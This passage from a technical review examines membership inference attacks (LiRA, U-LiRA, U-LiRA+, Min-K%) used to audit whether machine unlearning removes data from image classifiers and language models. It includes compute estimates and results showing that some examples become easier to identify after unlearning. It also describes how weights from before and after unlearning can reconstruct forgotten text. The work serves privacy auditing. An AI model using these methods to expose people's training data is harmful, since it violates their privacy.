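The attack as described does not seem to need anywhere near 10,000 runs per model. Each shadow model trained on about 2,000 dogs, so each forget set contains a tenth of them. About 128 of the 256 models trained on any particular dog. With 10,000 runs per model, that dog would be in the forget set about 128,000 times, but the attack uses only 256 of them. Twenty runs per model would supply 256 on average. Discarding SCRUB's unsuccessful runs requires some spares, but hardly 500 times as many. Kurmanji and colleagues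 may have meant 10,000 runs in total, although the paper twice gives the figure as a number per model. Hayes and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later used 40 runs per model.

Extra unlearning runs are also a poor substitute for extra training runs. The attacker trained only about 128 shadow models on a given dog image, so some of the 256 models that unlearned it must come from the same shadow model. Those models differ in what else they unlearned, but they share the random effects of one training run. To measure how much the scores vary between training runs, the attacker has to train more models.

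Other estimates are lower but still substantial. Naderloui and colleagues consider an attack on 1,200 examples with 30 unlearned shadow models for each, and estimate that it takes about 270 times as much computation as training one shadow model. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, report that ordinary LiRA, typically with 512 shadow models, takes about 4.8 GPU hours per example on CIFAR-10. That figure is for training a new set of models for each example. Reusing the same models for the whole dataset takes far less computation per example, but requires a large enough dataset to begin with.

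### New methods, new settings and larger models

An attacker can reuse the trained shadow models to test another unlearning method, but has to repeat all the unlearning runs. The same is true for each new setting of a method, because it changes the distribution of scores. Kurmanji and colleagues tried 25 combinations of two SCRUB settings and compared the models' error rates. Running the full attack on each combination would have taken 64 million unlearning runs. If the developer changes how the original model is trained, the attacker also needs new shadow models.

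Developers may therefore be tempted to tune a method against a simple attack and run LiRA only once, on the final version. The result is still a valid test of that version, but the developer has chosen its settings without knowing how other settings would perform against LiRA.

A larger dataset slows each unlearning run as well as each training run, even if the forget set stays the same size, because many unlearning methods train on the retain set. To forget 100 dog pictures, SCRUB made five passes over all the remaining training pictures.

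The compute required grows fastest when the model and the dataset grow together, as they usually do for language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters to run ordinary LiRA, without unlearning. In their main comparison of model sizes, they gave each model 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, so a model with ten times the parameters also trained on ten times the text and took roughly 100 times the compute. At the largest size, each of the 128 shadow models in an attack trained on about 20 billion tokens. In a test on a smaller model, increasing the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so an attacker can reasonably stop at 128. Each of those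 models still takes about as much compute to train as the target.

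## U-LiRA on CIFAR-10: 10,240 unlearned models

Kurmanji and colleagues ran the simple attack and LiRA in separate experiments, so any gap between the results could come from the attacks or from the models. In their 2024 paper on inexact unlearning, Hayes and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same unlearned models. Their per-example attack, U-LiRA (short for "unlearning LiRA"), took 10,240 unlearning runs for each method they tested, instead of 2.56 million.

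### How they ran the attack

1. They trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures.
2. For each model they drew 40 random forget sets of 200 dogs from its training data, and unlearned each set from a separate copy of the model. This gave 256 × 40 = 10,240 unlearned models.
3. They split these into 5,120 shadow models and 5,120 target models.
4. They discarded failed runs. A SCRUB run, for example, had to stay accurate on the retain set and be about as accurate on the forgotten dogs as on unseen ones.
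5. For each of the 5,000 dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set, they picked 128 shadow models that had forgotten it, 128 that had retained it and 128 that had never trained on it. They fitted one Gaussian to the scores from the first group and another to the scores from the last.
6. They tested each target model on the 200 dogs it had forgotten and on 200 it had never trained on. U-LiRA answered "forgotten" when the probability was above one half, and they averaged its accuracy over all the targets.

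For comparison they ran the Basic MIA on the same targets.

They tested seven unlearning methods. CF-k, EU-k, NegGrad+ and SCRUB appeared in the earlier experiments, and GradDesc is another name for plain fine-tuning on the retain set. NegGrad runs training in reverse, using only the forget set. SPARSITY fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero. They chose each method's settings from a grid. SCRUB's grid had 2,016 combinations, far too many to run U-LiRA on each.

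The written algorithm takes its never-seen scores from models freshly retrained without the example, but the experiment took them from models that had unlearned other dogs. The experiment's choice matches the membership game, in which the target is always an unlearned model.

It also means an unlearning method can pass the test by ruining the model. If a model gave the same output for every picture, no attacker could tell which pictures it had forgotten, and U-LiRA would score 50%. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) shows a milder case using reversed training on the forget set. When the learning rate was too high, U-LiRA's accuracy fell to nearly 50%, but the model's accuracy on validation data also fell by about 20%. A U-LiRA score therefore needs to be reported with the model's accuracy.

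### Why it takes thousands of runs

The algorithm as written would take far more computation, because it trains two models and does one unlearning run for every observation of every example. With 128 observations for each of 5,000 dogs, that comes to 1.28 million trainings and 640,000 unlearning runs. *Attribute-to-Delete* calls this infeasible in most cases and describes the procedure Hayes and colleagues used in practice, which needs less computation because all the dogs share the same models.

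Sharing models saves a great deal, but most unlearning runs still provide no forgotten score for any particular dog. The 5,120 shadow models amount to 128 trained models with 40 forget sets each. About 64 of those 128 models trained on a given dog. Each of them trained on about 2,500 dogs and forgot 200 at a time, so a run had a 200 in 2,500 chance, or 0.08, of forgetting that dog. The expected number of observations is

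64 × 40 × 0.08 ≈ 205

An average of 205 observations per dog leaves little to spare for a design that uses 128. The count varies by chance from dog to dog, with a standard deviation of roughly 20, so the lowest count among the 5,000 dogs would be only about 130 even if no run failed. Hayes and colleagues report that 128 was the largest number they could get for every dog after removing the failed runs. Halving the number of forget sets would have left some dogs with around 60.

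These observations are not fully independent, since each of the 64 models that trained on a dog forgot it about three times.

By the same rough conversion as before, in which SCRUB is 7.4 times faster than retraining, the 256 trainings and 10,240 runs take as much computing as about 1,640 retrainings, compared with about 346,000 for the earlier design of Kurmanji and colleagues. At six minutes per training, this is about a week of computing instead of four years. Half of the work only supplies targets, so an auditor with one real model to test would need just the shadow half, or about 820 retrainings.

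Later researchers reduced the design further:

| Evaluation | Trained models | Forget sets per model | Unlearning runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurmanji and colleagues | 256 | 10,000 | 2,560,000 |
| Hayes and colleagues | 256 | 40 | 10,240 |
| *Attribute-to-Delete* | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| *Deep Unlearn* | 64 | 10 | 640 |
| *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* | 3, plus 3 retrained | 1 | 3 |

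In two of its three settings, *Attribute-to-Delete* needs fewer runs because it draws every forget set from the same 1,000 dog images instead of all 5,000. Each model trains on about 500 of the 1,000 and forgets 200 at a time, which raises the chance of forgetting a given image from 0.08 to 0.4. If half of the 50 models serve as shadows, about 12 of them trained on that image, and they supply around 200 observations, as many as in the larger experiment. But because these observations come from so few training runs, the attacker learns much less about how scores vary between runs.

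*Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of unlearning methods for image classifiers, uses 640 unlearned models. Its search for good settings is larger than the attack itself, at 6,400 trials (32 sweeps of 200).

The last row of the table is a different kind of test. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls its evaluation U-LiRA, but trains only three shadow models, unlearns a whole class from each, and compares them with three retrained models. Three scores are too few to estimate a spread for each picture, and the attack uses statistics for each class instead. This makes it closer to a population attack, so a low score on it is weaker evidence of unlearning than a low score on full U-LiRA. A reported "U-LiRA accuracy" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many models were used.

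### What the two attacks found

Before unlearning, both attacks were more than 78% accurate. (For this test Hayes and colleagues used 128 of the original models as shadows and the other 128 as targets, since 40 copies of a model that has unlearned nothing are identical.)

After unlearning with SCRUB or SPARSITY, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which many papers would have reported as a success. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing on the same models was two to three times larger. For example, if the simple attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would have scored between 58% and 62%. Unlearning would then have removed about 86% of the attacker's original 28-point advantage as measured by the simple attack, but only 57% to 71% as measured by U-LiRA. So these methods removed a good part of the leak, but much less than the simple attack indicated.

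U-LiRA did much better than the simple attack on every unlearning method, even though the simple attack fits its rule to the target model itself. The two attacks still ranked the methods in a similar order.

The two attacks performed equally well before unlearning but not afterwards, probably because the original models were overfitted. These models had learned their training pictures very well but reached only 73% accuracy on test pictures, so a single cutoff on the loss could separate most trained dogs from most unseen ones. SCRUB's stopping rule then removes most of what a single cutoff can detect, but leaves differences for individual dogs that U-LiRA can still measure.

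Hayes and colleagues report this comparison as balanced accuracy and don't give a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so we can't tell from it how many dog images an attacker could have identified with near certainty.

The models again trained without augmentation, and on only half the data, so they probably leaked more than better-trained models would.

U-LiRA still works against newer unlearning methods. In *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) group the forgotten pictures by the original model's confidence and give each group its own target output, because treating all pictures the same way unlearns some too little and others too much. They report that their method resists U-LiRA better than the alternatives, but the attack's AUC is still 0.749, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

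### Forgotten dogs that became easier to identify

Average risk can fall while the risk to some individuals rises. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues found, for each of the 5,000 dog images, 100 target models that had unlearned it. They calculated U-LiRA's probability that the image had been in the training data, before and after unlearning, and averaged the change over the 100 models. Ideal unlearning would bring the probability to one half for every image.

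CF-k barely changed the probability for most dog images with the settings tested. The other methods lowered it for a large share of them, and SCRUB and SPARSITY lowered it for the most images. But every method raised it for some images, making them easier to identify as former training data after unlearning than before.

This can happen when a dog was hard to identify in the first place. Suppose models give an easy picture an average score of 5 if they trained on it and 4.8 if they never saw it, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An attacker who knows these numbers is right only 58% of the time. If unlearning lowers the average to 3.8, the gap from the never-seen average grows from 0.2 to 1, and the attacker is right 84% of the time. The same amount of unlearning would have been exactly right for a picture that started at 5 and had a never-seen average of 3.8.

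Models unlearn different examples at different rates, but a method like SCRUB stops based on the average over the forget set. By the time the model has unlearned a difficult example, it may have unlearned an easy one too much. Hayes and colleagues attribute much of the problem to this mismatch.

When they repeated the SCRUB experiment with cars and with trucks instead of dogs, unlearning again reduced the risk overall but left some pictures with a probability far above one half.

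Hayes and colleagues ask whether a method that consistently harms a small group should count as successful. For erasure requests, it should not, because each request comes from one person, and someone whose photograph has become easier to identify does not benefit from better protection for everyone else. A developer who used only the simple attack could not tell which people had been harmed.

### Harm to the retain set

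Most unlearning papers ignore the privacy of the examples that stay, on the grounds that anyone worried about their data could ask for its removal too. Hayes and colleagues call this view overly simplistic, because protecting people who ask for removal should not come at the expense of those who don't.

SCRUB and SPARSITY left more than half of the retained dog images more exposed to U-LiRA than they were before unlearning. NegGrad+ was the worst, at nearly 70%, and CF-k also harmed a significant share. These percentages count every increase, however small, so they measure how many images were harmed but not how badly.

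The likely cause is that these methods continue to train on the retain set to keep the model accurate. Extra passes over the same pictures increase overfitting, which makes those pictures easier to recognise as training data. Hayes and colleagues suggest doing this training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one example.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* finds a similar pattern with a population attack called ML-Leaks. The table gives the share of retained CIFAR-10 pictures that the attack correctly labelled as training data.

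| Unlearning method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 80.3% | 92.9% |
| Sharding | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| Sparsity | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| SCRUB | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Reversed training on the forget set | 79.1% | 88.0% |

(Another table in the paper gives 90.9% for retraining after unlearning.) Retraining and sharding are both exact unlearning methods, so if the rise under them is real, careless approximation cannot be the only cause. Even perfect unlearning may then expose people whose data remains in the training set, as *The Privacy Onion Effect* warned.

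However, the measure counts only retained pictures, so an attack that labelled every picture as training data would score 100%. Part of the rise could therefore come from an attack that applies that label more often and produces more false positives. U-LiRA's evidence is better on this point because it compares each retained dog picture with models that never trained on it.

An attacker who can query the model both before and after unlearning may learn still more. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* combined the outputs of both models in an attack that correctly labelled 96.1% of the retained pictures under retraining and 89.4% under SCRUB. *Dual-View Inference Attack* points out that the attacker could be a user who asked for unlearning, who would know when the model changed and could use the change to investigate other people's data.

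### Forgotten, retained or never seen

In practice an attacker may not know whether an example is still in the training data, so Hayes and colleagues also tried a version of U-LiRA with three possible answers instead of two. They fitted a third Gaussian to scores from models that had retained the example, then chose the answer whose Gaussian was highest at the target's score. Mistaking a forgotten example for a retained one counted as an error, even though the model had trained on both.

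The attack was at least as accurate with three possible answers as with two, although random guessing would now be right only a third of the time. Retained examples were easy to recognise, which raised the average accuracy. Most errors were confusions between forgotten and never-seen examples.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with the scores for one picture. Before unlearning, the forgotten and retained curves are identical, as they must be, and both are far from the never-seen curve. After SCRUB, the forgotten curve overlaps the never-seen one, while the retained curve remains separate. SCRUB did roughly what it should to the forgotten picture, but an attacker could still tell with confidence when the picture had been retained.

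*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* goes too far in taking this result as evidence that nobody can distinguish forgotten from never-seen examples using the unlearned model alone. These are the hardest two kinds of example to separate, but U-LiRA, which uses only the unlearned model, separates them better than chance in the two-answer test. The same paper describes its own three-way attack, which fits the Gaussians to the *change* in an example's score between the original and the unlearned model, but considers it too computationally demanding to be practical.

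### How much the attacker knows

U-LiRA needs only outputs from the target model, but the attacker must also know the training and unlearning methods and have very similar data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the shadow and target models each trained on half of the same 50,000 pictures, so any two of them shared about half of their training data. Few real attackers would have all this, and Hayes and colleagues concede that the attack "may not be realistic in most settings".

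They reply that privacy is generally a worst-case property, so an evaluation should come as close as it can to the best possible attacker. Testing with a weaker one creates a false sense of privacy. Grimes and colleagues make the same argument from the user's side. Without a strict guarantee, people care more about the worst that could happen to them personally than about the average over everyone else.

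This is a good defence of giving the attacker so much knowledge, but it doesn't apply to all the results. The main accuracy figures are averages over 200 forgotten dogs and 5,120 targets, so they don't measure the worst case. The probabilities for individual dogs come closer to measuring it.

Whether the assumptions matter depends on how the score is used. An auditor who works with the developer has the code, settings and data, so they can use U-LiRA as a measurement even if an outsider could not repeat the attack. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* makes the same distinction between attacks for evaluation, which usually assume a powerful attacker, and attacks meant to demonstrate a practical threat. U-LiRA's accuracy is therefore not the chance that a stranger could identify someone.

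Jebreel and Sánchez found ordinary LiRA much less effective and less reproducible under realistic conditions, which include how the developer trains the model as well as what the attacker knows. The worst-case reply does not answer this objection, because an auditor can give the attacker full knowledge and still insist on testing a model trained the way a company would train it. The models in the CIFAR-10 experiment were not trained that way.

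*Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) provides some evidence on what happens to ordinary LiRA when the attacker knows less. It separates three cases: the attacker knows the network's architecture and training settings, only the architecture, or neither. In all three, the attacker still knows the distribution of the data.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* tested its attack when the attacker assumes the wrong unlearning method, for example by training the attack on retrained models and then using it on a model that had unlearned by running training in reverse. The attack's overall accuracy dropped by at most 7.65%. It dropped by at most 4.04% with the wrong network architecture and at most 1.54% with the wrong dataset. These drops are small, but U-LiRA's could be considerably larger because, unlike this attack, it doesn't apply one rule to all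 examples or compare the model before and after unlearning.

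## Strong attacks on language models

The CIFAR-10 audit was practical because each shadow model was small and quick to train. Language models need far more computing, most of it in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning, a shorter second stage on a small dataset, needs little enough computing to repeat. An attacker who only wants to know about the fine-tuning data can start every shadow model from the same pre-trained model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

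### U-LiRA on PaLM 2

Hayes and colleagues took this approach in their 2024 paper on inexact unlearning, using PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on LIMA, a set of 1,000 prompts and high-quality answers from online forums, and added 300 examples of their own:

- 100 made of random letters and digits
- 100 questions about private details, such as Jane Doe's salary, with answers that reveal them
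- 100 harmless questions with false answers, such as that the moon is made of cheddar and cardboard

After 15 passes over the data, the model could complete every added example from its prompt. They then unlearned one group of 100 examples at a time, using either NegGrad (reversed training on the forget set) or GradDesc (fine-tuning on the retain set). They left out SCRUB because its designers had not built it for models that generate text, so the test might have been unfair.

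They fine-tuned 20 models on LIMA plus the added examples and 20 on LIMA alone. Within each set, the models differed only in the order of their training data. They then used each method to unlearn each group of added examples from the models trained on them. In each test, ten unlearned models and ten LIMA-only models served as shadow models, and the rest were targets. The attack compared the models' losses, averaged over the tokens in each text.

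The paper reports 2,400 models, calculated as 20 × 20 × 3 × 2. But the LIMA-only models are separate from the unlearned ones, so the two 20s should not be multiplied. The description implies 40 fine-tunings and 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 unlearned models. There are 2,400 ways to pair an unlearned model with a LIMA-only one.

The whole experiment probably took about as much computing as 75 fine-tunings. One fine-tuning with the added examples processes 1,300 examples 15 times, or 19,500 in all. A NegGrad run processes 100 examples ten times, or 1,000 in all, which is about a twentieth as many. If a GradDesc run makes ten passes over the other 1,200 examples, it processes 12,000, about three-fifths as many as a fine-tuning.

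On the private details and the false answers, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher throughout unlearning. It fell below that only on the random strings. The simple attack was much less accurate, so it would again have made unlearning look more successful than it was.

This experiment has a weakness that the CIFAR-10 experiment avoided. Its never-seen scores came from models that had not unlearned anything and had not trained on the other 200 added examples, whereas the never-seen scores for CIFAR-10 came from models that had unlearned other dogs. If unlearning 100 private details makes a model worse at all questions about private details, U-LiRA could identify the unlearned models even if they retained nothing about any particular answer. The high accuracy shows that the unlearned models differ from models fine-tuned on LIMA alone, but some of that difference may be unrelated to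 the individual examples. This may also explain part of U-LiRA's advantage over the simple attack.

Ten scores are also few for fitting a curve. A standard deviation estimated from ten values is typically off by about a quarter.

### When unlearning goes too far

Unlearning can hide an example and then expose it again, as it did with the random strings. After two epochs (passes over the data) of GradDesc, the unlearned models' losses on the strings overlapped with those of models that had never seen them, and U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply. From the third epoch its accuracy rose again, and by the tenth it was as high as before unlearning. The losses had kept rising past the normal level for an unseen string, so U-LiRA could now recognise the strings by their abnormally high losses instead of the abnormally low losses they had at the start.

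Random strings are probably easy to overshoot because they are unpredictable. Models that were not trained on a given string can predict its characters no better than chance, so their losses on it are similar, and a loss even slightly above their range stands out.

The losses on the private details, by contrast, moved slowly towards the range for data the model had never seen, and U-LiRA was still nearly 80% accurate after ten epochs. A developer who had to remove both kinds of data in one run would have no good place to stop, because two epochs would be about right for the strings but far too few for the private details.

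Hayes and colleagues tried to solve this by giving the unlearning method some of the attacker's own information. They calculated the average log probability that never-seen models gave to each random string. During unlearning, they left a string out of any step in which its log probability had already fallen below that average, and they stopped once more than half of the strings had dropped out. U-LiRA was still over 75% accurate. Many strings kept getting less likely after they had dropped out, probably because the model was learning to give *any* random string a high loss. (The paper's text gives the unlearning method as NegGrad, but the figure caption gives GradDesc.)

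Unlearning one example also changes the model's behaviour on similar ones, so it is hard to fix over-unlearning by choosing a stopping point for each example.

### U-LiRA+ and mislabelled texts

*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that even U-LiRA can miss a lot if the auditor tests the wrong examples. Auditors usually draw the forgotten and unseen texts at random from the same source. A model that has learned its task well handles many unseen texts as if it had trained on them, so the two groups may look alike even before unlearning.

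Their attack, U-LiRA+, keeps U-LiRA's statistical test but applies it to canaries, examples planted because they are especially likely to reveal a leak. The canaries are texts with the wrong label, such as an enthusiastic film review marked as negative. A model is unlikely to favour the wrong label unless it trained on that example. Goel and colleagues had used swapped labels on pictures of maples and oaks for much the same reason.

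Du and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, OPT-1.3b and Pythia-1.4b, to predict from a comment whether its writer was young or old and, in a second task, whether the writer's income was high or low. Both models predate GPT-4, which was used to simulate the commenters, so the comments should not have been in either model's pre-training data. After only two passes over the fine-tuning data, the models' accuracy in the age task was about 95% on training comments and 85% to 87% on new ones. These models overfit less than the CIFAR-10 models in earlier audits.

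For the age task, the auditors mislabelled 64 comments. Each model trained on a random half of them and then unlearned that half. Building separate shadow models for every comment would have taken at least 64 × 85 = 5,440 fine-tunings. Sharing the models across comments reduced this to 100, 85 for shadow models and 15 for targets. Each unlearning method then required 100 unlearning runs. On average, each comment had scores from about 42 shadow models that had unlearned it and about 42 that had never seen it.

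The table gives the share of forgotten comments that each attack identified in the age task, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Model | OPT, U-LiRA | OPT, U-LiRA+ | Pythia, U-LiRA | Pythia, U-LiRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 66.8% |
| Retrained | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.6% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 59.0% |
| KL | 1.7% | 13.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| NPO | 12.2% | 29.2% | 8.0% | 66.2% |
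| Task vectors | 17.7% | 54.6% | 14.1% | 63.5% |

Gradient ascent is another name for NegGrad. KL pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's. NPO treats the forgotten texts as answers the model should avoid. The task-vector method overfits a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

On OPT, gradient ascent looked almost as good as retraining under ordinary U-LiRA, but U-LiRA+ identified 17% of the canaries. The task-vector method made the canaries there easier to identify. On Pythia, three of the four inexact methods left the canaries nearly as exposed as before unlearning.

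Du and colleagues conclude that inexact unlearning methods fail across the settings they tried, but KL on Pythia is an exception, since its canaries were about as hard to detect as after retraining. An attack score that low is good evidence of unlearning only if the model also stayed accurate.

The test is too small to measure the false-positive rate of 0.1% precisely. Fifteen targets with 64 comments each give 960 cases, about half of them unseen. Since 0.1% of 480 is less than one, the attack can meet that rate only by labeling no unseen comment as seen. Zero errors in 480 cases is still consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%.

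The results for canaries also shouldn't be read as the risk to a typical person. On OPT after gradient ascent, an attacker could confidently identify 17% of deliberately mislabelled comments but fewer than 2% of ordinary ones. The first figure is the better test of whether the method removes what a model has memorised, and the second is closer to the exposure of an average user. Real datasets do contain some mislabelled and otherwise odd examples, whose owners may face something closer to the higher risk. (RULI, the attack by Naderloui and colleagues, also applies to text and likewise relies on chosen targets.)

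The same paper tests attackers who can compare the model before and after unlearning. They need the loss on each text from both versions, but no shadow models. Even against retrained Pythia models, one such attack identified on average more than 27 of the 32 forgotten comments with a single mistake. Exact unlearning therefore hides the forgotten data only from attackers who haven't seen the earlier model. The attack works because retraining raises the loss on forgotten texts to the normal level for unseen texts but hardly changes the loss on texts that were never in the data.

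An attacker with the weights from before and after unlearning could recover some of the unlearned text. When Pythia unlearned a single comment by gradient ascent, the attack reconstructed about 80% of its words. The share fell to 30–40% when the model unlearned two comments together. This risk mainly concerns developers who share model weights, because anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one.

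### LiRA on pre-training data

Fine-tuning data is easier to attack than pre-training data because the dataset is small and the model usually sees each example several times. Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models to test whether strong attacks also work on pre-training data. The models were similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and were trained on C4, a large collection of web text.

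These models had not gone through unlearning, so the study measures how much an attacker can detect *before* anyone tries to remove anything.

In the main experiment, each model trained for one epoch, as is common practice, and each attack used 128 shadow models.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
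| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every model size but never reached an AUC of 0.7. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to attack. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same AUC at every size because they trained larger models on more text, and they don't have a firm explanation for why AUC dropped at some sizes. When they trained all the models on the same amount of text, the attack worked better on the larger ones.

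The attack also made many mistakes among the texts it scored highest. Of the 1,000 texts it scored as most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 287 were not in it.

Even the texts the attack correctly identified were practically impossible to extract from the model. Given the first 50 tokens of the easiest one, an attacker would have to generate about 230,000 continuations to have a 90% chance of producing the next 50 exactly. A successful membership attack on a language model therefore doesn't mean the model will repeat the text.

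Adding shadow models had diminishing returns. On the 140-million-parameter model, going from 1 to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3%, from about 0.56 to 0.63. Going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, to 0.68, and going beyond 128 added almost nothing. These percentages understate the improvement because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The attack's margin over guessing roughly tripled between 1 and 64 models, from 0.06 to 0.18. With only 4 to 16 shadow models, another attack, RMIA, matched or beat LiRA.

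LiRA for images compares the model's raw output scores. For language models, comparing losses worked better, with an AUC of 0.678 versus 0.576 for raw output scores averaged over the text.

### Why repetition matters so much

The attack became much stronger when models were trained on the same text more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for two epochs on half of its usual data, so that it processed the same total number of tokens. The attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. However, the second epoch did not help the attacker at very low false-positive rates.

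With a small dataset, more training epochs made the attack much stronger. Against a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 524,000 texts, its AUC was 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three. After 13 epochs the attack was almost perfect.

This probably explains much of the contrast with PaLM 2, which was trained on 1,300 examples for 15 epochs. A high U-LiRA score on fine-tuning data is no reason to expect a high score on text that appeared once in a model's pre-training.

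It also limits what an audit of pre-training data can establish. For a model like the largest one in the table, an AUC of 0.55 after unlearning would not show that unlearning had worked, because the attack scores about the same before unlearning. The audit could still catch one kind of failure, in which unlearning pushes the loss on some web pages far above normal, as it did with the random strings, and so makes those pages easy to identify.

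### The compute for 128 shadow models

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic operations needed to train a language model at

6 × parameters × training tokens

At 20 tokens per parameter, as in the LiRA study, this comes to 120 times the square of the number of parameters.

We can convert operations into processor time using *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which reports that training a family of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters took about 200,000 hours on A100s, a type of Nvidia processor. By the rule of thumb, the training took about 7.7 × 10^22 operations, or roughly 3.8 × 10^17 per hour.

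| | 1 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations for one model | 1.2 × 10^20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Operations for 128 models | 1.5 × 10^22 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| A100 hours for 128 models | about 40,000 | about 200 million |

A well-funded laboratory could run the smaller attack. The larger one would occupy 10,000 A100s for more than two years. Newer processors are faster, but commercial models also train on much more text than this. Wei and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training 128 models of 70 billion parameters on that much text would take about 8 × 10^26 operations, almost 11 times the figure in the table.

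Using 8 shadow models instead of 128 would cut the computing to a sixteenth, but the attack would be noticeably weaker. Attacking a 70-billion-parameter model would still require pre-training eight models of that size.

A strong attack also has to run unlearning on the shadow models, and how much computing this adds depends on whether the method goes through the retain set. If it makes one full pass over the retain set, a run takes about as much computing as retraining, because the original model was also trained on its data only once. Nobody would choose such a method, since they could retrain instead. If the method uses only the forget set and a small sample of other text, a run might take a thousandth of the computing of pre-training. Ten runs on each of 128 shadow models would then add only about as much computing as 1.3 pre-training runs. Most of the computing for a strong attack on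 large language models would therefore go to training the shadow models, whereas on CIFAR-10 most of it went to the unlearning runs.

### What auditors use instead

Auditors of large unlearned models mostly use attacks that require no training at all. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared five:

- *Loss* uses the model's average loss on the text.
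- *Zlib* divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, because repetitive text is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it.
- *Reference-based* subtracts the loss of another model that already exists.
- *Neighbourhood* compares the loss on the text with the average loss on slightly altered copies, which takes extra queries.
- *Min-K%* uses only the least likely tokens, such as the bottom 20%.

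Min-K% scores a text using only the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, because common words are easy to predict in any text. An unseen text usually contains a few surprises, such as a name or a number, and training on the text makes them less surprising. For a text of ten tokens with K set to 20, the score is the average log-probability of the two least likely tokens.

All five are population attacks because they apply one threshold to every text. Zlib and the reference-based attack adjust for how hard a text is to predict, as LiRA does with its separate curves. But they use a single number for each text, which doesn't show how much the loss on that text normally varies between models.

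MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning copyrighted text such as news articles and Harry Potter fan fiction, measures privacy leakage with Min-K% scores. An auditor needs only a few queries per text, but the score is meaningless unless the attack works on the original model.

In 2024, Duan and colleagues tested five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, comparing training text with held-out text from the same collection. Against the largest model, the attacks had AUCs between 0.511 and 0.558 on the collection as a whole, where random guessing would give 0.5. Computer code from GitHub was the only part on which any attack exceeded 0.6.

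They give two main reasons. First, the models had trained on a huge amount of text for only about one epoch, so they retained little about any single document. Second, the unseen texts overlapped heavily with the training data. In an average unseen Wikipedia article, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training set. For GitHub the figure was 76.9%. An attacker who calls such a document "seen" counts as wrong, even though the model trained on much of what it contains.

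Some earlier attacks seemed to work far better because researchers had chosen unseen texts written after the model's training data ended. An attack could then succeed by detecting differences between older and newer writing. An auditor of unlearning can make the same mistake by comparing old forgotten articles with recent unseen ones.

Duan and colleagues also changed a small fraction of the words in texts that the models had trained on. The attacks then confidently classified the edited texts as unseen, often with more confidence than for texts that really were unseen. An unlearning method could therefore score well on the exact wording of a text the model was meant to forget while the model retained its content.

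The weak results could have meant that the attacks were too simple or that there was little membership signal to find. The later LiRA experiments suggest both were true. With 128 shadow models, an attacker could do clearly better than guessing on most model sizes, but still not well.

### Texts inserted at random

An auditor can avoid mismatched comparisons by deciding at random which texts go into the training data. To build the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues took book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts, and randomly assigned each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in pre-training (some smaller sets used fewer levels). The texts that appeared zero times are a fair comparison group because they were chosen at random. For each main model, they also trained a standard version without any of the inserted texts.

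The table gives the AUC of four attacks on biographies in their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. Min-K%++ is a later version of Min-K%.

| Attack | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Min-K% | 0.537 | 0.651 | 0.896 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
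| Zlib | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The number of copies affected the attacks' success far more than the choice of attack did. When a biography appeared 64 times, the plain loss perfectly separated seen biographies from unseen ones, so a per-example attack could not improve on it before unlearning. When a biography appeared once, all four attacks were close to guessing. Book passages and test questions showed the same pattern.

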